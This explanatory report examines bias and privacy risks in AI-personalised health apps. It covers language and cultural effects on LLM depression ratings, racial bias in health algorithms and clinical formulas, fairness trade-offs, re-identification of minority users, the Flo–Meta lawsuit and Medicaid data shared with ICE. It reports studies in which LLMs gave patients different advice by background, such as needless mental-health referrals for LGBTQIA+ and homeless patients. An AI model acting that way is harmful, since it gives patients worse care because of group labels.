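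Each figure comes from 30 answers about one case, so the true rate for English, measured at 30%, could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The experiment shows that language affects the recommendation, but Wong did not ask doctors what the right advice was, so it doesn't show which speakers got the better recommendation.

### Depression in English and Chinese

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) tested how language affects judgements of depression. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from an imaginary friend who had no energy and found it hard to concentrate. The models rated how depressed the friend was, and how likely they were to recommend a therapist, on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers collected 800 pairs of ratings in July 2025.

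| Model | Rating | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Depression | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Recommend a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Depression | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Recommend a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

In English, both models rated the friend as more depressed and were more likely to recommend therapy. ChatGPT's difference of 1.5 points is too small to matter much, but DeepSeek's difference of 23 points could decide whether a bilingual user gets help. If an app used DeepSeek's ratings and offered support to everyone who scored above 50, it would flag the English message and miss the Chinese one.

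Each model was instructed to answer as a person with a Chinese or American background would. Part of the effect may therefore be accurate imitation, since Chinese-English bilinguals also tend to view mental health care more favourably when they read about it in English. An app that gives advice should not copy this difference, because a user's need for treatment does not depend on the language she types in.

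The choice of model can matter even more than the language. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to create 880 automated raters, which assessed 189 interviews. Even among raters that were reasonably accurate overall, two picked at random made different decisions about whether to flag a participant in 40% of cases, on average. A company that switches models could therefore change who gets flagged even if no one's health has changed.

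### Signs of depression in ordinary language

Some systems look for signs of depression in how people write, without asking them about it. One common sign is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which may reflect a focus on oneself. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested this sign on the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were white, and the two groups were similar in age and gender balance.

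White participants with more severe depression used "I" words more often. Black participants used these words more than white participants overall, but their use did not vary with the severity of their depression. Words expressing self-criticism, worthlessness or a sense of being an outsider were likewise linked to depression only in white participants. A program that relied on these clues could misclassify a Black user's ordinary writing as a symptom and fail to detect signs that she was getting worse.

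Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict depression scores from the posts. When a model was trained on white participants' posts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the scores of other white participants (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but only 0.13 with those of Black participants. The correlation for Black participants was still 0.13 when the model was trained on other Black participants' posts. Better representation in the training data, a common remedy for bias, therefore did not help in this study.

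Rai told Penn Today that one possible reason is that the models need more data from Black people, and another is that stigma keeps Black people from showing signs of depression on social media. The signs could also be in something the study did not measure, such as tone of voice. If stigma is the reason, private messages to a health app might reveal more than Facebook posts do.

Later research has not settled the matter. A review of reviews from December 2025, *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, still lists first-person language as the most consistent linguistic sign of depression. In August 2026, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* described the evidence for a racial difference as emerging. It is too early to conclude that first-person language fails as a sign of depression for all Black Americans, but it would be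 reckless to rely on it for them.

"I" words also seem to be a weak clue to depression in some other languages. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between these words and the severity of depression in Korean speakers with bipolar disorder. This may be because Korean speakers often leave out the pronoun, but the patients' diagnosis might also explain the result. An older study of posts on the Chinese site Weibo, *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, found that these words mattered little for detecting depression.

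Some vocal signs of depression may carry over better between languages. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites research linking slower speech to depression in English, Spanish and Dutch. According to the paper, pitch measures are likely to fail in tonal languages such as Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes one word from another.

### Replying in the user's language or dialect

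A reply in the user's language may not suit her culture. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate how strongly a person from Mexico, Chile or the United States would express various emotions. They compared the ratings with survey answers from 598 people. Each model gained a point for every survey pattern it reproduced and lost one for every pattern it reversed.

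All six models scored higher when the prompts about Mexicans and Chileans were in English instead of Spanish. Gemini's score rose from 2 to 6. In the survey, Latin Americans expressed emotions more strongly than European Americans did, but Gemini and two other models reversed this pattern in Spanish. The researchers suspect that the models learned more about Latin American culture from English texts. The test did not involve health advice, and patients who read only Spanish still need replies in Spanish. But developers should check the content of those replies separately, because fluent Spanish can make a poor cultural fit harder to notice.

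An AI assistant that imitates a user's dialect can put her off. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), 498 Black Americans who speak African American English were asked difficult questions about two short videos. One assistant offered suggestions in standard American English and another in African American English. Participants trusted the standard-English assistant more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. These differences were small, around 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but participants' overall preference for the standard-English assistant was clearer.

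Some participants enjoyed hearing their own dialect. Others found the imitation unnatural or mocking, and one disliked the idea of a programmer who wasn't Black making an AI talk that way. The assistants used prepared phrases that GPT-4 had translated into the dialect, so a more natural version might have done better. Participants were also doing a video trivia task, and people may want a different tone when they are ill.

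By contrast, 487 speakers of queer slang in a parallel experiment showed no clear preference. They found the slang-using assistant more frustrating but also felt more connected to it. Developers therefore cannot assume that one minority group will reject what another rejects.

People can also reject an imitation while still wanting replies that reflect their culture. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, interviewed 12 users of AI companions, some of whom disliked overt references to race but still expected culturally distinctive responses. The safest default for a health app is to understand the user's dialect and reply in plain language. The app could switch to her dialect if she asks.

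## How does bias enter predictions and treatment advice?

An app can classify Nadia's background correctly, interpret her messages accurately and still serve her worse than other users because its predictions are biased. Developers may train a model on unrepresentative data, or have it predict a convenient substitute for illness, such as spending. A model trained on text can also learn associations between groups and diseases that are irrelevant to the patient's case.

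### Missing and distorted records

Genetic studies have long underrepresented people of non-European ancestry. Geneviève, Martani and colleagues (2020), in *Structural racism in precision medicine*, cite an analysis in which 96% of participants in 2009 were of European ancestry. Seven years later, the number of samples had grown from 1.7 million to 35 million, but the European share was still 81%. If a laboratory has few records from people of a patient's ancestry, it often cannot tell a dangerous gene variant from a harmless one, which makes a personalised estimate of cancer risk less useful to that patient.

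Geneviève and colleagues also cite a review of enrolment decisions by more than 70,000 people, which found no significant difference between ethnic groups in their willingness to take part. Distrust of researchers is a common explanation for low minority enrolment, but the design of studies and access to them seem to matter more, and researchers can change both.

More records help only if they are accurate. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recount an experiment in which half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. If a hospital's records contain such ratings and a developer trains a model to predict them, the model will learn to underrate Black patients' pain, and ten times as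 many records would only make it reproduce that error more precisely. Rai and colleagues' study of depression and Facebook posts showed that adding a group's own data does not always help either.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help. Health systems applied it to some 100 million people, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it automatically selected patients in the 97th percentile and above for the programme and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's advice.

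*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Race was not an input, so the bias could not have come from recording a patient's race incorrectly.

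Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees a doctor whenever she needs to, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $7,000. An algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure need would rank the second woman as needing less help, even if it predicted both costs perfectly. Developers who checked its predictions against actual spending would not detect the bias.

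Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also retrained the algorithm using data on patients' health. The original had missed nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, and PBS reported that the new version missed fewer than 8,000, an 84% reduction in bias.

This result is hopeful because the improvement came from a better target and did not require the algorithm to know anyone's race. It still left a gap. Diagnoses also have a milder version of the same flaw as costs, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on record. In KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), Obermeyer discusses the industry's progress since then.

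A health app can make the same mistake with a different proxy. If it learns to send the messages users tap on, it treats a tap as a sign of better health. Nadia's app did something similar when it lowered its estimate of her motivation because she ignored the evening walks. The app would also record a failure when a user reads a message on a shared family phone and follows the advice without tapping.

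### Associations learned from text

An LLM learns which words tend to appear together, rather than learning to predict a single target like cost. If its training texts often mention gay people in connection with depression, the word "gay" can make a mental health referral more likely, even when the patient has hurt his wrist.

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested whether LLMs make different medical decisions when only the patient's background changes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, the version published in April 2025 covered nine LLMs and 1,000 emergency department cases, each written in 32 versions, for a total of more than 1.7 million outputs. One version of each case left the patient's background out as a control.

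The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically justified. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, and often recommended basic tests or no tests for those with low or middle incomes.

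The result for scans is the easiest to judge, because a patient's income has no bearing on whether a head injury needs a CT scan. The mental health result is harder to judge because some of these groups do have higher rates of depression, so slightly more screening could be sensible. But those rates cannot justify a sixfold increase among people who came in with unrelated problems. A needless referral takes time, can insult the patient, and may lead a doctor who reads it to take the physical symptoms less seriously.

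### Mental health referrals in later tests

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. If a model gives every gay patient the same recommendation, whatever brought him to hospital, it is responding to the label instead of the patient's condition.

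One might expect a system that looks up medical literature to do better, and in part it does. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, from May 2026, tested OpenEvidence, which tens of thousands of American doctors use every day, on 100 of these emergency cases with 20 labels. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across groups. Its advice on mental health screening was not:

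| Patient's label | Mental health screening recommended |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Homeless | 78–87% |

A likely reason for the split is that guidelines specify when to order a scan for chest pain but leave more room for judgement about who needs a mental health assessment. Where the literature has no firm answer, the model may rely on associations.

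Those associations vary in direction. Tessler, Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs’ clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 invented cases of dizziness and found that mental health referrals were less likely for homeless patients and Black transgender women. Perhaps the models linked the dizziness to something else, such as drugs or dehydration. Whatever the explanation, a developer cannot correct this bias by simply lowering the referral rate for certain groups, because that would worsen it for some complaints.

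### Race in tests of newer models

Recent results for race alone are more reassuring. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on six pain cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They presented each case with patients of four races and both sexes, either stating the patient's identity or only suggesting it through a name. They then compared every answer with the one given for a white man in the same case.

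None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a 0–10 scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. In the first part of the study, which used four small models, gaps of about 20 percentage points remained possible, which would be a serious disparity. The study is therefore good evidence on pain ratings but much weaker evidence on prescriptions.

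The choice of model mattered far more than race. The white male reference patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) gave 120 real emergency cases to five model families (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) and changed only the patient's race. Changing the patient from white to Black altered the triage level, on a five-level urgency scale, in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings.

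Those percentages alone prove little, because LLMs often give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite a test in which six models did so for 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated prompts. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often, and across the five models the Black patient got the more urgent level in 462 readings and the white patient in 112. The readings are not independent, because they come from repeated runs of the same 120 cases, but all five models gave the Black patient the more urgent level more often.

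The two studies are compatible because an effect that appears in a small share of cases barely changes an average. When Wang and colleagues had teams of AI agents discuss each case and agree on a decision, the average racial gap never exceeded 0.07 of a triage level, but it remained in all 20 combinations of model and team structure. Telling the final agent to be fair made no difference.

It is less clear whom this bias harms. Overall accuracy was about the same for Black and white patients, and the bias was towards more urgent care for Black patients, whom human doctors undertreat. But in a crowded emergency department, seeing one patient sooner makes another wait longer.

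Models that show no bias in triage may still show it in treatment advice. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave ten psychiatric cases to four models and found little racial bias in their diagnoses, but often worse treatment plans when the patient was African American. Ten cases is a very small sample, and the models are now old. The newer audits did not include GPT-6. On this evidence, crude racial bias in short medical cases has become hard to detect, but bias linked to homelessness, sexuality and gender identity was still large when researchers last tested for it.

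### When a group label should be an input

Since bias can arise without a label, a developer might try to fix it by adding one, so that the model can learn what is different about each group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show why this can backfire. They compare a personalised model, which knows the patient's group, with a generic model trained without that information, and propose two conditions for the "fair use" of a group label:

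1. A group's error rate under the personalised model ≤ its error rate under the generic model
2. A group's error rate when it reports its own label ≤ its error rate when it reports any other group's label

The first condition means that no group gets worse predictions because the model uses group membership. The second means that no group would get better predictions if its members reported a different group. A developer can check both by training one extra model.

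Suppose a diabetes app predicts whose blood glucose will rise. It has 900 users from the majority and 100 from a minority, and its generic model is wrong about 20% of each group. The developer adds ethnicity as an input, with these results:

| Group | Users | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 180 (20%) | 144 (16%) |
| Minority | 100 | 20 (20%) | 26 (26%) |
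| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 170 (17%) |

The overall error rate falls from 20% to 17%, so a developer who looks only at the total would see an improvement. But minority users disclose a sensitive fact and get worse predictions as a result, which violates the first condition. If the model would be wrong about only 18% of them when they reported belonging to the majority group, it would also violate the second condition.

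The majority can benefit without this harm. If the app uses the personalised model for the majority and the generic one for the minority, it makes 144 + 20 = 164 errors, fewer than with either model alone. Meeting the conditions here therefore leaves nobody worse off, which is the strongest argument for them.

### How more information makes predictions worse

An extra fact about patients can make predictions about them worse. One cause is that simple models add up a separate correction for each trait. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented disease that affects all 25 young men and all 25 older women in a dataset, but none of the 24 young women or 27 older men.

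The generic model predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. The personalised model adds points for being young, which correctly identifies the young men as ill, and points for being female, which correctly identifies the older women as ill. Young women get both sets of points, so the model wrongly predicts that all 24 of them are ill. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all the remaining errors are for young women.

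This also happens with real patients. The researchers trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding age and sex to the model reduced the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In four of six medical datasets, the most common type of clinical model had a significantly higher error rate than necessary for at least one group.

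A model predicted which of 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury would die in intensive care. Adding race and sex to the model reduced the error rate by 8.1 percentage points for white men but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. For men in the "other" category, the error rate would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any race except their own.

A model can pass the test and still perform poorly, as the same dataset shows. Adding race and sex reduced the error rate for Black women by 3.5 points, so the model met the first condition. Yet it was still wrong about 55.5% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. A separate model trained only on Black women did far better. The test sample was only about 400 people, so the figures for Black women are rough, but the gap is wide enough to show that "no worse than the generic model" can be a very weak standard.

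The conditions also do not cover the choice of prediction target. An algorithm that predicts health spending could be given race as an input. If Black patients tend to cost less than other patients with the same records, the algorithm could predict their costs more accurately by lowering their scores. It would then meet the first fair-use condition but send even fewer Black patients to the programme for extra help. Developers therefore need to choose an appropriate target before they test the inputs.

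Bias is hardest to check for in small groups. In the diabetes example, six extra errors among 100 people could be due to chance, and a developer could learn almost nothing about a group with only 15 users. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to ask for a sensitive fact if the developer cannot show that it improves predictions.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Even when the prediction target is well chosen, people disagree about what makes predictions fair. One standard is equal calibration, which means that if the app tells people they have an 80% risk of depression, about 80% of them should turn out to be depressed, whichever group they belong to. Another is equal error rates, which means that healthy people in every group should be equally likely to get a false alarm, and depressed people in every group should be equally likely to be missed.

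When a condition is more common in one group than in another, a model usually cannot meet both demands. Suppose an app screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, with 400 depressed people in group A and 100 in group B. In each group, the app flags 80% of the depressed people, and 80% of the people it flags are depressed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged and depressed | 320 | 80 |
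| Flagged but healthy | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy | 600 | 900 |
| False alarms among healthy people | 13.3% | 2.2% |

A flagged person is equally likely to be depressed in either group, and the app misses the same share of depressed people in each. But a healthy person in group A is six times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. The developer could reduce false alarms in group A by requiring stronger evidence before the app flags its members, but the app would then miss more of those who are depressed. All three rates can be equal across the groups only if depression is equally common in both or the predictions are perfect.

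The choice should depend on what a flag leads to, because better engineering cannot settle it. If a flag only leads to an offer of free counselling, a false alarm does little harm and missed cases matter most. If it goes into a medical record that an employer or insurer might see, a healthy member of group A has good reason to object to a sixfold risk of a false alarm. The rates may also be wrong, because group B's count of 100 cases may be low partly because some people with depression were never diagnosed.

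### Race in clinical formulas

Doctors argued about group labels long before apps used them, because several standard formulas adjust a patient's result for race. The best-known example estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 2009, a widely used American version multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function, on average, than white participants with the same creatinine level.

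The adjustment could delay a transplant. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment received an estimate of 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, and had to wait until her kidneys got worse. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new formula without race, which laboratories have widely adopted.

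Defenders of race adjustments point out that ignoring a real average difference also causes errors. If a formula underestimates a Black patient's kidney function, a doctor might prescribe too low a dose of a drug or turn the patient down as a kidney donor. Critics answer that race is a crude proxy for whatever causes the difference. A woman with one Black parent gets either the full 15.9% adjustment or none, depending on which race is on her record, and records are often wrong for people of mixed heritage.

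The effect of removing race from a medical formula depends on the formula, so a general rule is hard to defend. In Bio(un)ethical's interview *When should race be used in medical algorithms?*, the physician James Diao discusses formulas for lung function and heart disease. Race-based lung formulas use a smaller expected lung size for Black patients, so they can classify damage from smoking or polluted air as normal. Without race, more Black patients would get a diagnosis, and some would qualify for disability payments, but some might also be refused surgery or a physically demanding job. For heart disease, removing race can lower the estimated risk for some Black patients, who might then not get a preventive drug.

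Suriyakumar and colleagues sensibly argue that a model should include race only where there is evidence that it improves predictions for the groups concerned. They add that even a real improvement can hide underlying problems. If race improves a prediction because it stands in for bad housing or poor access to care, the model treats these as fixed traits of the patient, and nobody is prompted to change them. A direct measure is better where one exists. To assess kidney function, for example, doctors can test for cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on race.

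Evidence on whether a racial or ethnic label helps a particular group is often missing. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model, but notes that research is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. Developers will probably have to test for themselves whether a label helps Somali or Native American users. That test requires some record of users' ethnicity, even if the final model never uses it.

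## Who can see the data, and who is harmed by it?

A developer who records users' ethnicity can check whether an app serves every group equally well, but other people may also obtain the record. Companies, courts and government agencies can obtain what users type, where they live and what the app has guessed about them. The harm depends on the user as much as on the data. Most people would lose little if an official looked up their address, but someone in the country illegally could be deported.

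### Where one message goes

Suppose Nadia asks her app, "Can I take my tablets with lunch during Ramadan?" The question reveals that she takes medicine, that Ramadan matters in her household and that she is not fasting. Her phone sends it to the company that runs the app, which probably stores it on servers rented from a cloud provider. If the company also rents its LLM, it sends the model's developer the question and any parts of her profile needed for a useful answer. Each of these companies may keep a copy for a while to fix faults or investigate misuse.

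The app may also contain a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made component from another company. Some SDKs record how people use an app and send the results to an advertising business. If the app reports "opened Ramadan advice" with an identifier for Nadia's phone, the business can start showing her advertisements for fasting apps without seeing her exact words.

Data brokers gather information about people from apps, shops and public records, combine it and sell it. A broker could use the identifier on Nadia's phone to link her interest in Ramadan with what she buys and the street she lives on. She has probably never heard of the broker, so she would not know whom to ask to delete the data.

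Courts and government agencies can also obtain the same data. A court can order a company to hand over records even if its privacy policy promises confidentiality. In November 2026, a district judge ruled that New York City had to comply with a federal subpoena (a legal demand for records) for information about residents of a homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026). Those were not health records, but a health company can receive a subpoena too. An agency may not need a subpoena if a broker will sell it the data.

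Most of the commercial transfers have an ordinary purpose. A small charity that makes an app for Somali mothers cannot train its own LLM or run its own data centre, so it may depend on more outside companies than a large technology firm does. But each extra copy of the data is one more that somebody can steal, demand or forget to delete.

### Guessing what users do not say

Some of the most sensitive data in a profile may be facts that the user never entered. Each of the following can show up in records that do not mention it:

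| Sensitive fact | Possible clues | How the guess can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | A missed period, a folic acid reminder, a higher resting heart rate | The user is trying to conceive, or has had a miscarriage |
| HIV status | An HIV drug on the medicine list | Some of these drugs also prevent infection in people without HIV |
| Religion | A month of waking before dawn, no lunch in the food diary | The user cooks for relatives who fast |
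| Immigration status | Public insurance that covers only emergencies | Some lawful immigrants also get only emergency cover |

One clue is usually weak, but a program can combine several by multiplying the odds:

Odds after the clues = starting odds × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2 × ...

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 users fasts during Ramadan, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. People who fast are 10 times as likely as other users to wake before dawn all month, and eight times as likely to look up the time of sunset. Nadia does both, which makes the odds that she fasts 80 to 99, a probability of about 45%. If she also leaves lunch out of her food diary, and people who fast are 15 times as likely to do that, the odds become 1,200 to 99, a probability of about 92%.

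Her attempt to keep her lunches private would therefore lead the app to calculate that she almost certainly doesn't eat them. That probability would be too high because the app multiplies the odds, which is valid only if, among people who don't fast, those who wake before dawn are no more likely than others to look up the sunset. Nadia does both because her family is fasting, so the second clue should raise the odds much less than it does in the calculation.

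A guess about someone can harm them by revealing a secret, but it can also harm them when it is wrong. For example, a man who takes a drug to prevent HIV could face the same prejudice as someone with the virus if an insurer or a relative wrongly inferred from his medicine list that he had it.

This kind of profiling once required structured data, but Matlin, Claron and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in migrant health*, warn that LLMs can pick personal details out of ordinary text and combine them, including any errors, into a profile. They also warn that AI can reconnect data that had been separated or anonymised to protect the people in it. They argue from earlier literature and do not measure how often this happens to migrants. But the first warning is plausible, because in the experiments on implicit personalisation even small models picked up signs of a user's background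 from talk about food and hobbies.

### Why removing names protects some people less

Companies and researchers often remove names before they share records, but others may still be able to work out whom a record describes. This risk, called re-identification, is much greater for members of small groups.

Take a town of 40,000 people, in which 36,000 speak the majority language at home and 200 speak a particular minority language. A company shares health records from the town without names, but leaves in each person's language, sex, five-year age band and whether they have diabetes. Suppose that 6% of residents are in the age band 50 to 54, half of those are women, and 15% of those women have diabetes. Applying the filters one at a time gives:

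| People remaining | Minority-language speakers | Majority-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 36,000 |
| Aged 50 to 54 (6%) | 12 | 2,160 |
| Women (half) | 6 | 1,080 |
| With diabetes (15%) | 0.9 | 162 |

A neighbour who knows these four facts about a majority-language speaker still can't tell which of about 160 matching records belongs to that person. For a minority-language speaker, only about one record matches, and the neighbour can then read everything else in it, such as a diagnosis of depression.

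Even with an average of 0.9 matches, the woman may not be unique. Each of the other 199 speakers has a 0.45% chance of matching her description (0.06 × 0.5 × 0.15), so the chance that none of them matches is 0.9955^199, or about 41%. If the neighbour picked one of the matching records at random, the guess would be right about 66% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for the majority-language speaker.

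If two women match and both have depression on record, the neighbour learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is whose.

These figures assume the file covers the whole town. If it covers only one resident in ten, a single matching record could belong to another woman, which gives everyone some protection. That protection disappears for a woman whose neighbour has seen her use the app and so knows she is in the file.

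The company could make the data less precise, but this would not help her much. Using a 20-year age band, which contains 24% of residents, would raise the average number of matches only from 0.9 to 3.6. Hiding every group with fewer than ten people would protect her record, but it would also remove her group from the published results, so nobody outside the company could see whether the app was failing them. Privacy-preserving techniques can make this trade-off less severe but cannot remove it.

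Conversations are harder to anonymise than tables of data. Even if someone deleted Nadia's name, address and account number from her chats, her husband would still recognise the woman with diabetes who makes lentil soup for eight people at sunset and asks about taking her tablets with lunch.

### Flo Health and Meta

A lawsuit over Flo, a period-tracking app, shows how users' intimate answers reached advertising companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes the survey every new user had to complete. It asked whether she wanted to get pregnant or only track her cycle, when her last period had started, how long her periods and cycles lasted, and when she was born. Later versions added the option "I'm pregnant".

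Flo told users it would keep their health information confidential, but its app contained software development kits (SDKs) from Google and Facebook's owner, Meta. An expert witness compared an SDK to a part that a car maker buys from a supplier. Using one is normal, but the buyer is supposed to check that it works.

Meta's SDK did nothing until the app triggered it, and Flo's developers decided which events to record and what to call them. Some of those events captured information about menstruation and pregnancy, which the SDKs sent to Meta and Google. The court also had evidence that Meta used the data it collected for its advertising business and machine-learning technology.

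The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had already acted against Flo. According to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*, the FTC found that the data Flo shared carried an advertising identifier instead of names and addresses. Flo stopped sharing the data in early 2019 and settled with the FTC in 2021, agreeing to tell its customers what had happened and to get their permission before sharing health information.

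In the users' own lawsuit, Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. Meta did not settle, arguing that there was no proof it had obtained the data intentionally. On 1 August 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had broken California's Invasion of Privacy Act by eavesdropping on or recording users' communications without their consent. In September 2025, Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

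Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025) reported that the users sought $5,000 per class member from Meta. Their lawyer estimated that there could be 1.6 million claimants, which would bring the total to $8 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported that Donato signalled he favoured the users' plan for calculating damages but did not rule on it at the hearing.

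The other three companies agreed to pay a total of $59.5 million, and the court scheduled a hearing on those settlements for 29 October 2026, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms representing the users. As of its June 2026 update, the page listed the verdict against Meta but no award of damages.

The case is limited evidence of harm to minorities. Women who track their periods are not a small group, the data dates from 2016 to 2019, and the jury decided whether users had consented but did not decide whether anyone had lost a job or faced harassment. However, the court accepted that losing control of private information is a concrete injury in itself, even if a company later anonymises it.

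The route matters more than the app, because developers can put the same kind of component in a diabetes coach. The small-group problem applies to the events that component records. An advertiser learns almost nothing from a report that a user "changed language to English", but "changed language to Somali" narrows the field to very few people in most American towns. Pregnancy data has also become more dangerous since 2022, when the US Supreme Court let states ban abortion. A prosecutor in a state with a ban might want to see a record of a pregnancy that ended early.

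### Medicaid data and immigration enforcement

The largest recent case of a government reusing health data involved data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, rather than from an AI health app. It matters for AI-personalised health interventions because it shows what can happen to an address that somebody provides to get care.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, a group of states alleged that CMS secretly transferred Medicaid data to the Department of Homeland Security in June 2025. In July, a formal agreement gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's deportation agency, access to databases with the records of more than 78 million people.

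According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025), CMS appeared to have given ICE access to all information about every Medicaid patient, including citizens. Yet ICE seemed mainly interested in the current addresses of people who were in the country unlawfully. In the August 2025 order, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred the use of the suing states' data for immigration enforcement. He objected that the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without a proper process for deciding to do so, but he did not find such sharing unlawful in general.

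The agencies then wrote new policies, and in December Chhabria allowed part of the plan. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), federal health officials may share information from the 22 suing states with ICE only if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes from Medicaid.
2. It concerns only noncitizens who are not living in the United States lawfully.
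3. It discloses only their citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number.

If officials cannot separate this information from data about citizens, lawful permanent residents or people's health, they are not allowed to share it. The states had also argued that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, prevented the sharing of information such as patients' addresses. Chhabria disagreed because HIPAA regulations permit disclosures for law enforcement, and he counted immigration enforcement as law enforcement.

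### What happened to the files

CMS broke those limits within days. In January 2026 it sent ICE a dataset about refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. Another dataset, sent on 7 January, contained the records of millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that ICE passed improperly shared data to Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir operates ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation.

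Court filings in July 2026 revealed the transfer to Palantir and showed that attempts to delete the data had missed some copies. While trying to share records from states outside the lawsuit, CMS accidentally sent ICE the dataset of millions a second time. An ICE official declared that staff had deleted this new copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen ICE users still had the dataset from January. The official could not promise that no other copies existed.

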